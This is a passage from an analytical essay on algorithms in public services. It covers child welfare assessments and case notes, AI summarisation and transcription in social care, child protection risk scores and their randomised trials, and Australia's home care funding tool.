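Rotterdam's caseworkers were not told what happened to their entries, but staff at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest knew what happened to theirs and adjusted them accordingly. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months at the agency, which serves about 900 families, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 staff.

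The state requires the agency to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment. A caseworker scores a foster child's needs and behaviour within 30 days of the child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. The designers of CANS meant it to help the people around a child share information and plan services. The state later added a calculation, apparently rules-based, that uses the scores to set payments to foster parents, who receive more for children with higher needs. Seventeen of the 20 staff described CANS as the "rate-setting tool".

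CANS scores cover a child's behaviour over the past 30 days. Staff complained that the scores leave out the people the child can rely on and the trauma behind the behaviour, which can affect a child for years. An agency could add questions about both. It would be harder to add one about the empathy that, according to one supervisor, keeps some foster parents beside a child whatever happens. The supervisor told the researchers that this empathy is sometimes all it takes and that there is no way to put it in CANS.

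Staff did act on that kind of knowledge, but they did it by entering false data. When foster parents thought the rate was too low, caseworkers raised the child's scores until the calculation produced a higher rate. They had a good reason, since children often suffer when a placement breaks down. The payment rule also meant that when a child recovered in a good home, the scores fell and the foster parents got less money. CANS had no field for recording that a placement was working and worth paying for, so caseworkers exaggerated the child's symptoms. The Dutch data-entry staff similarly shaped their input to get the result they wanted.

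High caseloads distorted the scores further. Caseworkers are supposed to interview teachers and other adults in the child's life, but many had time to interview only the foster parents, who gain from a high score. The agency also judged caseworkers partly on whether they submitted the assessments on time.

These distortions matter beyond the payments, because developers are now building algorithms from structured assessments of this sort. A child who recovered in a good home may appear not to have improved, since the caseworker kept the scores up to protect the placement. A risk score trained on such records would underrate the best foster homes. Saxena and colleagues relied on what staff told them and did not measure how often staff inflated scores or by how much, so the size of this error is unknown. Twelve of the 20 staff also said that the first assessment gave them a useful baseline.

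The agency's own tool, Seven Essential Ingredients, caused less trouble, although it too produces ratings. A team discusses the child and the caregivers under seven headings, such as relationships and caregiver capacity, and spends most of its time on the ones that matter in that case. The ratings do not set anyone's pay. Managers refused to combine them into a single index because they expected people to manipulate it. Most staff preferred this tool to CANS, but 11 of the 20 said it added to an already heavy workload.

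### What case notes hold

The same agency trains its staff to write detailed notes on every contact with a family, and documentation takes up about half their time. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022) analysed 9,719 of these notes on 310 families in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and it produced 17 groups. The researchers read the most typical notes for each group to work out what it was about, then asked caseworkers whether they agreed.

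Many of the findings from the caseworkers' notes concerned practical obstacles, which risk scores built on a family's problems rarely include. Caseworkers were looking for housing, explaining court hearings, getting medical consent from parents who had lost custody, and working out who would drive a child to a visit. One note records that a father refused to let the mother see the children in his home. A table of missed visits might show her only as a parent who had not turned up.

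The notes also have gaps. Staff follow agency guidelines on what to record about each visit, under headings such as "Concerns", so even the narrative partly follows a set form. Parents do not write the notes, and staff write far more about some families than others. A quarter of the families had seven or fewer recorded contacts with staff, while another quarter had 40 or more. Families that staff watch more closely will probably have more faults on file.

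*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and Guha, 2023) took up this concern and found that the child welfare system itself puts families at risk by surveilling them heavily and giving parents little say in decisions. The 2022 paper had recommended case notes as a basis for better decision tools, but Saxena, Moon and Guha warned against feeding case notes to language-processing systems because the notes contain biases.

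### Language models that read and write the notes

A language model could have repaired the worst fault in Rotterdam's comment field, because it can easily distinguish "no desire to achieve results" from "desire to achieve results". Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), which the UK government published, describes an opportunity to use AI to get more out of children's case records. Much other text goes unused, including the free-text fields in Australian home care assessments, which are not used in the funding calculation.

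But a summary can also lose information, and if it reads fluently, the reader may see no obvious sign that anything is missing. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports research led by Sam Rickman on how language models summarise the case notes of adults receiving care. His team gave the models real notes in two versions that differed only in the person's gender. Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and it was more likely to omit or play down the same needs in women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council could therefore avoid this bias by testing models before buying one, but it is often unclear which models councils are using.

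Language models now write many of the notes as well. Transcription tools record a conversation between a social worker and a client, transcribe it and draft the official record. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 85 local authorities were using these tools in social care, according to the charity CARE (2026). Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland during 2025, according to the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026).

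The social workers mostly liked the tools, which saved time on paperwork, and several found that this improved their relationships with clients. Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, thinks that social workers could spend considerably more time with the people in their care. That would add to local knowledge, because a worker who is not typing can look around the room. A recording may also preserve a remark that she would not have thought worth writing down.

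The errors were sometimes serious. CARE reports that false warnings of suicidal thoughts had appeared in official records. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, and Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as calling current evaluation "limited and light-touch". Social workers take full responsibility for checking the drafts but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are, according to the extract in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. A worker who reads the draft the same afternoon will probably notice an invented suicide warning but is less likely to notice a missing sentence. A colleague who opens the file a year later has no way of telling that the sentence is missing.

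An audio recording also misses whatever nobody says aloud. In one of the American case notes, a caseworker wrote that a foster child's fists were clenched while his mother held him during a doctor's examination. A transcription tool would have captured the doctor's questions but not the clenched fists, unless the caseworker added that detail afterwards.

A caseworker might not think to add missing observations to a draft that already looks complete. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) discusses writing as part of how social workers form a professional judgement. A worker who has to describe a visit in her own words may realise only then what had bothered her about it. Correcting an account she didn't write is a different exercise, though nobody seems to have measured how it affects the decisions that follow.

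### A help desk where the tool passed on skill

The best evidence that a language model can capture what skilled workers know comes from a software company's customer support desk. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 agents who answered customers by text chat while their firm introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, using data on how each turned out and which agents performed best.

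Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about twice that, and their messages came to resemble those of the best agents. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with six months' experience and no assistant. When the software failed, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement, so they had evidently learned from it. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

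This is a serious objection to the idea that tacit knowledge must stay with the person who has it. Nobody asked the best agents to explain their methods, and many of them probably could not have done so. The assistant learned what worked from thousands of examples. The doctors who watched the syphilis specialist eventually found his cue in much the same way, but in the assistant's case nobody had to identify what the best agents were doing.

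Chat support suits this approach unusually well because the customer and the agent communicate only by typing, so the transcript records nearly everything the agent observes about the customer. A caseworker on a home visit may base her judgement on a smell or on who answers the door, but a model trained on her notes gets only what she wrote down.

The company also knew quickly whether a conversation had solved the problem, and could tell from thousands of results which agents were good. A child welfare agency would struggle to identify its best caseworkers this way because its feedback is slow and patchy. If it took the model's examples from the workers who closed cases fastest or submitted their CANS scores on time, it would spread the habits that those measures reward.

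Customers of one software product also tend to have the same problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the AI assistant helped support agents most with moderately rare problems, which an individual agent seldom sees but for which the assistant still had enough examples. Local knowledge of a family often applies only to that family, so a model has no other examples to learn from. It might learn from many case notes that a caseworker should ask about relatives nearby, which would be a useful prompt for a novice, but it could not learn from other families' notes that this child's grandmother lives in the next street.

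## Child protection: risk scores that advise a worker

Caseworkers' notes and codes in a family's file matter again when someone reports the family a second time. American child protection agencies receive about four million reports a year from teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and neighbours, and they cannot visit every family. Staff often have only minutes to decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends it to an investigator, or "screen out" the report. Families often never learn about the reports that staff screen out.

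Since 2016, several counties have given child protection staff risk scores estimated from past records. Staff use the scores as advice and still make the decisions themselves. Child protection has unusually good evidence, including randomised trials, on how well this arrangement preserves their knowledge in practice.

### From a phone call to a score

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe the process in one large Colorado county in the February 2026 version of *Better Together?*, their account of a trial there. A hotline worker writes down what the caller alleges. The next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers reviews the report. One member looks up the family's history while another types notes, and somebody reads the allegation aloud. A member, usually the supervisor, then opens the tool and reads out a score for each child, and the team talks until everyone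 agrees.

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the tool. They fitted a lasso regression to about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, each linking a child to a report. This method gives every input a weight and shrinks the weights of less useful inputs to zero. The tool estimates the chance that the agency will move the child from home into foster care within two years.

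The tool converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The chance of placement rises faster near the top of the scale. It is less than 0.5 percent for a child with a score of 1, 14 percent at 15, and 48 percent at 20. If one picks at random a child who later went into foster care and a child who did not, the first will have the higher estimate about 76 percent of the time.

Most of this predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection. The team could already look up nearly everything the score uses, so the tool mainly saves the team the work of finding and combining the records.

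Douglas County, also in Colorado, has a similar tool with 460 predictors. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studies the teams that use it and shows how much the predictors leave out.

| Information | Does it affect the score? | Does the team have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier child protection reports on the family | Yes | Yes |
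| Parents' court and criminal records | No | Yes |
| What the caller has just alleged | No | Yes |
| Whether the caller is believable | No | The team has to judge |
| Who lives with the child now | Not reliably | If the caller mentions it |

The model in the county Grimon and Mills studied predicted danger to a child without using the allegation, partly because the text of new reports never reached the state servers that ran it. The agency also chose to keep some information for the workers alone, to remind them that their own diligence mattered.

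The omission can raise or lower a score. A child who has never been reported before will probably get a low score even if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long history will probably get a high score even if the new complaint describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The county used examples in training to teach workers not to decide by the score alone.

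Little of the missing information is tacit. The allegation is text that a different tool could read. The team also has less local knowledge than a caseworker on a home visit, since most of its members have probably never met the family. It relies on the caller's account, details from past investigations, and what its members know about local services and the people who make reports. The investigator who later visits the home learns much more but does not see the score.

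### Foster placement as a proxy for harm

The developers trained the model to predict foster placement, which is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records. They could not train it to predict maltreatment itself because much of it goes unnoticed.

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, launched the first automated tool of this kind. The original version used a second proxy by predicting whether somebody would report the child again. The county later dropped that prediction. Its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. For example, an angry former partner can report a family repeatedly.

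Placement is harder to trigger than a phone call, but it is still an official decision that depends on whether the agency investigated, what the investigator thought and whether a court agreed. If nobody investigated, a child in danger appears in the training data as a child who was not placed, which is the selective labels problem again. If a county has been too quick to remove children from poor families, the model will learn to score poor families high.

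*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that a team from the auditing organisation Eticas found similar patterns when it audited another child protection model. Children with a relative who had passed through the agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and the income of their municipality fell. The link between relatives may partly reflect real risk, because maltreatment can recur within families. But the agency's contact with one child also raises the predicted risk for that child's relatives, whether or not the contact was justified.

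Placement also doesn't measure whether an investigation would help. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) summarises a complaint by several groups of researchers that these tools focus on a family's deficits and ignore its strengths. One review it cites found tools that used a family's cooperation with caseworkers to predict maltreatment, when the agency might have used the same information to check whether its own help was working. The agency may also already know a high-scoring family well. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, 30 percent of the children with the highest score had been investigated within the previous year, and another visit might have added little.

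Even so, the score is a reasonable guide to danger, so a team that ignores it gives up useful information. Grimon and Mills linked the score to hospital records that the developers did not have. Among children whose teams never saw a score, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds that researchers associate with maltreatment.

### How teams in Douglas County used the scores

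Teams in Douglas County mostly ignored the risk score. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings at which caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score, and it told teams to open the tool only after they had reached an initial view. A team spent about 12 minutes on the average report, going through the family's history and then the allegation.

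By then the caseworkers had a judgment of their own to defend. If the score matched it, they remarked on that and moved to the next report, and the researchers never saw a team question such a score. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated them. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the chance of placement at each score, which would have shown what the 12 meant, but nobody discussed it. If the score contradicted their judgment, they usually looked for faults in the tool.

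The researchers found only two decisions that a score changed. In one, the team had screened out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to reconsider some cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, the team had screened out a report of sexual abuse because the agency already had a report open on the same child. A score of 20 made one caseworker uneasy enough to alert the colleagues who were handling the open report. Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, so the share of scored decisions that changed is higher than two in 207. The researchers found no statistical association between scores and decisions.

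The caseworkers knew a good deal that they could weigh against the score. They trusted doctors and police officers more than parents in the middle of a divorce. They knew which services a family could get without an investigation, and they screened out four reports because a social worker or substance abuse counsellor was already involved. They also considered how problems combined. A parent's regular drinking did not justify an investigation by itself, but driving the child while drunk did. In one case they thought the score was too high because it counted old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. According to the report, the child lived part-time with a new step-parent. A county could record this by asking who sleeps in the home.

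Some of their other reasons were weaker. One caseworker explained a low score by saying that the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, although the tool did not use parents' criminal records. Several did not know which records it used, and some admitted they had not read the training material. In another meeting the team screened out a report of neglect with a score of 19. A caseworker pointed out that the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school. These reasons were less clear-cut than Meehl's broken leg. They may have reflected a fair reading of a household under strain, or the team may have been looking for excuses not to visit.

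The transcripts do not record what happened to the children, so readers cannot tell from them which overrides were right. But they show a bias in when the teams used their knowledge. High and low scores alike omit the allegation, but the caseworkers brought up the omission only when they disagreed with the score.

The county built the tool with Vaithianathan's centre, and Eiermann and colleagues had no part in developing it. They recorded the meetings soon after the tool was introduced, and the county has updated it since.

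### Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, one call screener recommends what to do and a supervisor makes the final decision. The county's tool uses more kinds of records than Colorado's tools do, including birth, Medicaid, mental health, substance abuse, jail and probation data, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. A parent who pays privately for drug treatment presumably appears less in these records than one who relies on public services. Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, defends the tool by saying that without it staff would make about 15,000 screening decisions a year with very imperfect information.

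For a time after the launch, faulty database queries filled in zeros for some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with those the tool should have shown. Most were the same or close, but some errors moved a family across the threshold at which the county required an investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Staff decisions had in general moved closer to the scores after the launch, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

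This is good evidence that the staff were not simply deferring to the tool, but weaker evidence that they knew something the county had not recorded. The correct scores came from the county's own data, and the screeners could open the same files. A screener who saw a string of past investigations in a file had reason to doubt a low score, even without local knowledge. The check worked because screeners still read the files, and it could fail if they came to rely on the score instead. Chouldechova had also co-written a 2018 paper on the tool's development.

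For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors in the same office. After five years, the tool was still a source of tension. Workers decided how far to rely on it based partly on what they knew about the context of a case and partly on what they believed the tool could do. They also felt pressure from the organisation, and they knew that the tool predicted something different from what they were trying to decide.

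In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, an overlapping group, compared the workers' decisions with the decisions the scores alone would have produced, and found that the workers reduced racial disparities. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never designed the tool to run without staff. That is true, but researchers need some comparison of this kind to find out what the staff add.

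Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to screen in a report with the same score and similar characteristics. Senior workers may have learned to recognise danger or become more afraid of missing it. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because Rittenhouse and colleagues report that after making a recommendation, screeners did not learn what happened to the family. Kahneman and Klein would not expect good intuition to develop without that feedback.

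The tool has outlasted most of this research. The county replaced the original model in late 2018, and a third version followed in 2019. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, describe the tool as still in use and the third version as the latest. It now has two default rules:

| What the tool finds | Default | What staff need in order to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| A score above 17, with a child aged 16 or under | Investigate | A supervisor's explicit approval |
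| A score below 11, with no child under 12 | Do not investigate | No special approval |

In both situations the screener sees a notice instead of a number. The rules apply only to reports classed as general protective services, which are mostly about neglect, because state law requires the county to investigate every report of what the statute defines as abuse.

Under these two defaults, a screener who has heard something alarming about a low-scoring family can recommend an investigation without special approval, but one who knows that a high-scoring child now spends most nights with a reliable grandmother has to convince a supervisor. There is a good reason for this, since a child can die if a reassuring judgement is wrong. But over many cases it means that the office will use alarming knowledge more readily than reassuring knowledge.

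The default may also have reduced some of the effect of prejudice. Before the launch, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by about three points and the gap in removals from home by 1.7 points, or nearly half. The changes were concentrated among high-scoring reports, where the default applied. The estimates come mainly from comparing the years before and after the launch, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Vaithianathan also led the tool's development, and she and Putnam-Hornstein jointly lead a wider research programme on risk models in human services.

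Families have the most local knowledge, but they and their lawyers are not allowed to know the score, AP reported. So a mother, for example, cannot point out that the man whose record raised the score moved out last year.

### Four tests of the score's effects

Researchers have since compared what happens to families when staff can and cannot see a score.

| County | Who could see the score | How access varied |
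|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills's Colorado county | Teams deciding whether to investigate | At random by household |
| Douglas County, Colorado | Teams deciding whether to investigate | At random by team and day |
| A large county in the western United States | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Mornings only, for technical reasons |
| Northampton County | Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny | At random |

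The most detailed results come from the first of these trials, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills followed the children through hospital records for the whole state. When teams could see the score, injury admissions averaged about 13 per 100 children instead of 17, a reduction of 21 percent. The estimate is uncertain (p = 0.068), with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 43 percent fewer admissions to 2 percent more. A broader index of harm, combining six kinds of hospital visit, also improved, and the evidence for that is somewhat stronger (p = 0.046).

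The teams achieved this by choosing different families at the same scores, not by investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Children they screened out with the tool's help later suffered less harm than those screened out without it, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent.

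The developers were involved in this trial, though not in measuring the outcomes. Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and the record of which group each household was in, and the trial is part of the research programme she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. The hospital data came separately, from the state's hospital association. The February 2026 version leaves out 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings, because the notes showed that the tool was not consulted at those meetings.

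The Douglas County trial, reported in 2025 by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who also co-wrote the transcript study, found much less. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became a little shorter, and that disruption from COVID-19 left the trial too small to detect effects on the children. The trial's design also made the comparison less clear, because a family reported twice could come before a team with the score on one day and a team without it on another.

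The third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), did not assign access to the score at random. It compared morning meetings, where a county's software could display the score, with afternoon meetings, where it could not. The study used about 130,000 records, each linking a child to a report. Teams with access investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the rest to a less intrusive form of assessment, but the effects were small and faded over time. The comparison is fairly weak because the kinds of report differed between mornings and afternoons, and the researchers did not know when each meeting before the launch had taken place. One of the two researchers is again the tool's developer.

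The same paper reports that the score predicted removal from home better than the teams' decisions did. Predicting removal was the tool's only task, whereas the teams had to decide whether the current allegation met a legal standard. Their decisions scored lower because they answered a different question, as happened with the Indonesian villagers' rankings of their neighbours' poverty.

Northampton County is the only one of the four where staff clearly did more for the children with the highest scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, while lower-risk cases changed little. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no sign that the score widened racial disparities.

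The fall in referrals is encouraging but harder to interpret than a fall in injuries. A child in foster care has left the home that people were reporting, so referrals might drop even if the placement was unnecessary. The placements could also cause problems for the next version of the model. If the Northampton score predicts placement, as the others do, and high scores lead to more placements, the county's new records will make the model look more accurate than it is.

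### Why the results differ

The staff in these counties were making different kinds of decisions. A screening team only decides whether to investigate a report, and the law often dictates that choice based on the allegation alone. Northampton's supervisors could influence decisions about services and placements, for which a prediction based on the family's history may be more directly relevant.

The contrast between the two Colorado trials is more puzzling, because the tools and teams were so similar. Sample size and the method of randomisation may account for much of it. The order of events may also have contributed. In Douglas County the team discussed the report, reached a view and then opened the tool. In Grimon and Mills's county the team heard the allegation, looked at the score and then had its discussion. Seeing the score first can change what a team discusses, whereas a team that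 has already talked will mostly just agree or argue with it. No trial has compared the two orders, although doing so would be inexpensive.

The meeting notes give this idea some support. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely by a similar amount to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in complicated reports, such as those where the notes included signs of uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared workers from piecing together a long history, so they could concentrate on what had changed in the family.

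### Whether the workers' own knowledge caused the gains

If that explanation is right, the tool helped because the workers had information that the tool lacked. The trial makes this plausible without proving it. It randomised access to the score, so it measured the effect of giving workers the score. To measure how much the workers' own judgement contributed, the county would have needed a third group of families for whom the tool decided alone, which the law did not permit.

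Grimon and Mills simulated the missing group, in which the tool alone would decide. They ranked the children whose teams had not seen a score and assumed that the agency investigated the top 30 percent, the same share as the teams had investigated. Where this matched the team's choice, the outcome was already known. If a team had investigated a child below the cutoff, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the tool. If a team had not investigated a child above the cutoff, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

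Even with this generous assumption, automation did worse than teams with the score, whatever realistic benefit a visit was assumed to have, though the difference could have been due to chance. The simulation showed a clearer difference in who would be investigated. Automation would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did on their own, with no sign that it would have reduced harm more.

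A second exercise tested whether the county should require an investigation at the highest scores, as Allegheny does by default. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams had screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average if the team had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above if it had. Requiring an investigation might therefore have protected some children whose teams worked without the tool. Teams that had the tool seem to have identified most such children without a rule.

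The workers improved their choices among children with similar scores, so they were using something besides the score. But this may have been recorded information rather than tacit knowledge. The tool reduces several hundred inputs to a number from 1 to 20, and a team that goes back to the file can recover details lost in the score. The team can also see criminal records, which the tool does not use. The emergency doctors' result was stronger because they did better than chance among patients who matched on every item in their score.

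The score may also have worked partly as a reminder to think about the family's history, whatever the number was. However, for 11 percent of the children whose teams were supposed to see a score, the team tried to open it and found it temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the control group, so looking for a score was apparently not enough of a reminder.

Eiermann and colleagues suggest studying newer tools that analyse the written description of a case. A county could run a sharper test by checking such a tool's ratings against hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did. If workers' choices still predicted which children came to harm among cases the tool rated alike, the workers would have to be using something beyond the family's history and the caller's words, such as a memory of the last investigation or a sense of which callers exaggerate.

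## Home care: funding levels that assessors cannot change

Staff in the American child protection offices could set a risk score aside, though some needed a supervisor's approval. Assessors in Australian home care ask the assessment questions but must accept the funding level that the Integrated Assessment Tool calculates. Since 1 November 2025, that calculation has decided how much government-funded help an older person can have at home.

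The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so its result is an entitlement rather than a prediction.

### From an interview to a funding level

The Support at Home programme pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and physiotherapy. Applicants first talk to an assessor, for up to three hours if their needs are complex. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), assessors can enter the answers through a website or an app, or write them on a paper form and type them in later. The questions cover everyday tasks, memory, mood, social life, frailty and medical conditions. The form also contains 11 established clinical tests, some of which assessors use only when earlier answers call for them.

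Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the calculation. The first identifies what the person can do, and the second considers how well the person's needs are already being met. The third adds "compounding factors", complications that distinguish people with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations.

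The tool contains some statistics as well as rules. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need. If the experts saw only those answers, their estimates could not reflect anything the answers left out.

A person who qualifies for ongoing Support at Home services gets one of eight funding levels, each with a quarterly budget. Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?* lists the amounts that applied from November 2025.

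| Level | Annual budget (A$) | Increase over the level below (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,731 | – |
| 2 | 16,034 | 5,303 |
| 3 | 21,966 | 5,931 |
| 4 | 29,696 | 7,731 |
| 5 | 39,697 | 10,001 |
| 6 | 48,114 | 8,417 |
| 7 | 58,148 | 10,034 |
| 8 | 78,106 | 19,958 |

An error of one level can reduce a person's care by about A$5,000 to A$20,000 a year. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category.

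A second worker, the assessment delegate, makes the formal decision. At a Senate hearing in 2026, Senator David Pocock asked officials what the delegate was for, since the delegate could not change the result. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Julia Atkinson of the health department replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. On this account, the delegate confirms that the answers describe the person accurately, and those answers determine the funding level.

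### Where the assessor's knowledge drops out

An assessor can still use her judgement when she chooses the answers. If a man tells her he manages fine in the kitchen, but she can see that he has not cooked for weeks, she can record that he needs help. The department stresses this role, and a spokesperson said that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Tacit knowledge can therefore affect the funding level if the form has a relevant question.

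Assessors have less to go on when they don't see the person's home. Greg Pugh, another health department official, told the Senate that around 24 percent of assessments took place over the phone. A phone call may be adequate for somebody who has simple needs and describes them frankly, but it is a poor way to assess somebody who plays down her difficulties, because the assessor has little except that person's account.

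Open Forum makes the related criticism that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and the errors compound when the tool combines them. This is only partly right. If the errors are independent, some scores will be too high and others too low, so a total can be more reliable than any single test. But a proud or frightened client may understate every difficulty, and adding more tests does not cancel out errors that all go in the same direction. An assessor who notices the pride can allow for it, and is more likely to notice it in person.

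Some of what an assessor learns will not fit any question on the form. The form has free-text fields, but Atkinson told the Senate that the algorithm does not use them because that was "not practical". Assessors use the text to write a support plan, which sets out how the person might spend the money. A note that a woman's neighbour has stopped bringing her meals may affect which services the plan recommends, but it cannot increase the budget for them unless the assessor can also record the change in a coded answer. Rotterdam's model did take into account whether a caseworker had written something, though it would have been better to ignore that too.

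Excluding the notes from the calculation has an advantage, because including them would require interpreting prose, and assessors who wrote vividly might then get more money for their clients. A government could avoid this problem and still use the notes by asking a person to read them whenever an assessor thinks the funding level is wrong.

The calculation can also give too little weight to something that is on the form. People with motor neurone disease lose the use of their muscles, often quickly, so their needs at the interview are a poor guide to their needs a few months later. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the government announced a priority assessment pathway for them in June 2026, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. The diagnosis is as good a reason for an override as Meehl's broken leg, and an assessor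 with the power to override the tool could have acted on it in the first week. Assessors had no such power, so patients waited seven months for an exception that covers only their disease.

### What the trials tested

The department had consulted its assessors at length about the form. It began work on a prototype in 2020 and held a small trial in 2022, with actors playing the older people. Flinders University oversaw the trial, and assessors in it could override the result. A larger trial ran from April to July 2023, when 22 organisations completed 22,002 assessments of real clients.

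The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report* (2023) lists five channels for feedback. Assessors could answer monthly surveys, join fortnightly online meetings, send emails, or write in an online chat for which 968 of them had registered. The department also phoned the organisations. Most assessors said that using the tool had been a positive experience, and the department counted their suggestions by theme:

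| What assessors asked for or reported | Comments |
|---|---|
| Cognitive tests were harder to use with First Nations clients and those from other cultures | 130 |
| More free-text fields | 36 |
| More specific help text, for example on what "with some help" means | 32 |
| A "not applicable" option throughout the form | 28 |
| More choices where the only answers were yes and no | 22 |

These figures count comments, so one assessor may have made several of them. Some comments show exactly how a fixed answer can mislead. A blind client, for example, cannot complete a test involving a clock, and because the form had no "not applicable" option, it gave a false picture of what that client could do. A yes-or-no question about driving left no room to explain that a person had stopped by choice or lost their licence.

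Several of the assessors' comments matter more now that the answers determine funding. The second layer depends on whether a person's needs are being met, and assessors said the help text did not explain that question well enough. A few added that the question made little sense for hospital patients, because staff were meeting all the needs that would become a problem once they went home.

Adding a "not applicable" option could change a person's funding level, because the calculation can use coded answers but not free text. Atkinson told the Senate that one of the main pieces of feedback from the trials was how much assessors valued free text. The department had learned that its fixed answers did not describe some clients adequately, but the free-text boxes it kept for the missing details had no effect on funding.

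The trial's sample also had gaps. Participation was voluntary, and the department missed its targets for First Nations people, people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, and assessments in hospital. It warned in its report that the results might not be representative, particularly for these groups. Weighting the data can correct for having too few First Nations clients, but not for a memory test that works badly for those who took part.

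### The question outside the reviewers' scope

The department asked a consulting firm, Taylor Fry, whether the trial data were good enough to build a classification system on. The firm mainly considered a system that would at first run alongside funding assessments without setting anyone's funding directly, and it thought such a period was prudent before full use. The possibility that a human would still make the final decision was also important to its opinion.

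Taylor Fry said its scope did not include examining whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker", and it did not review the modelling. It understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it, and that the results would inform how much responsibility a person kept.

It also found little data for some scales and tests. Assessors had used the two incontinence scales and the depression scale in fewer than 3 percent of assessments, probably because few clients met the conditions for them. They had rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. A large dataset can therefore include few cases for a particular answer. Three percent of 22,002 is 660 people, which is enough to study incontinence in general but not among, say, people with dementia in remote areas.

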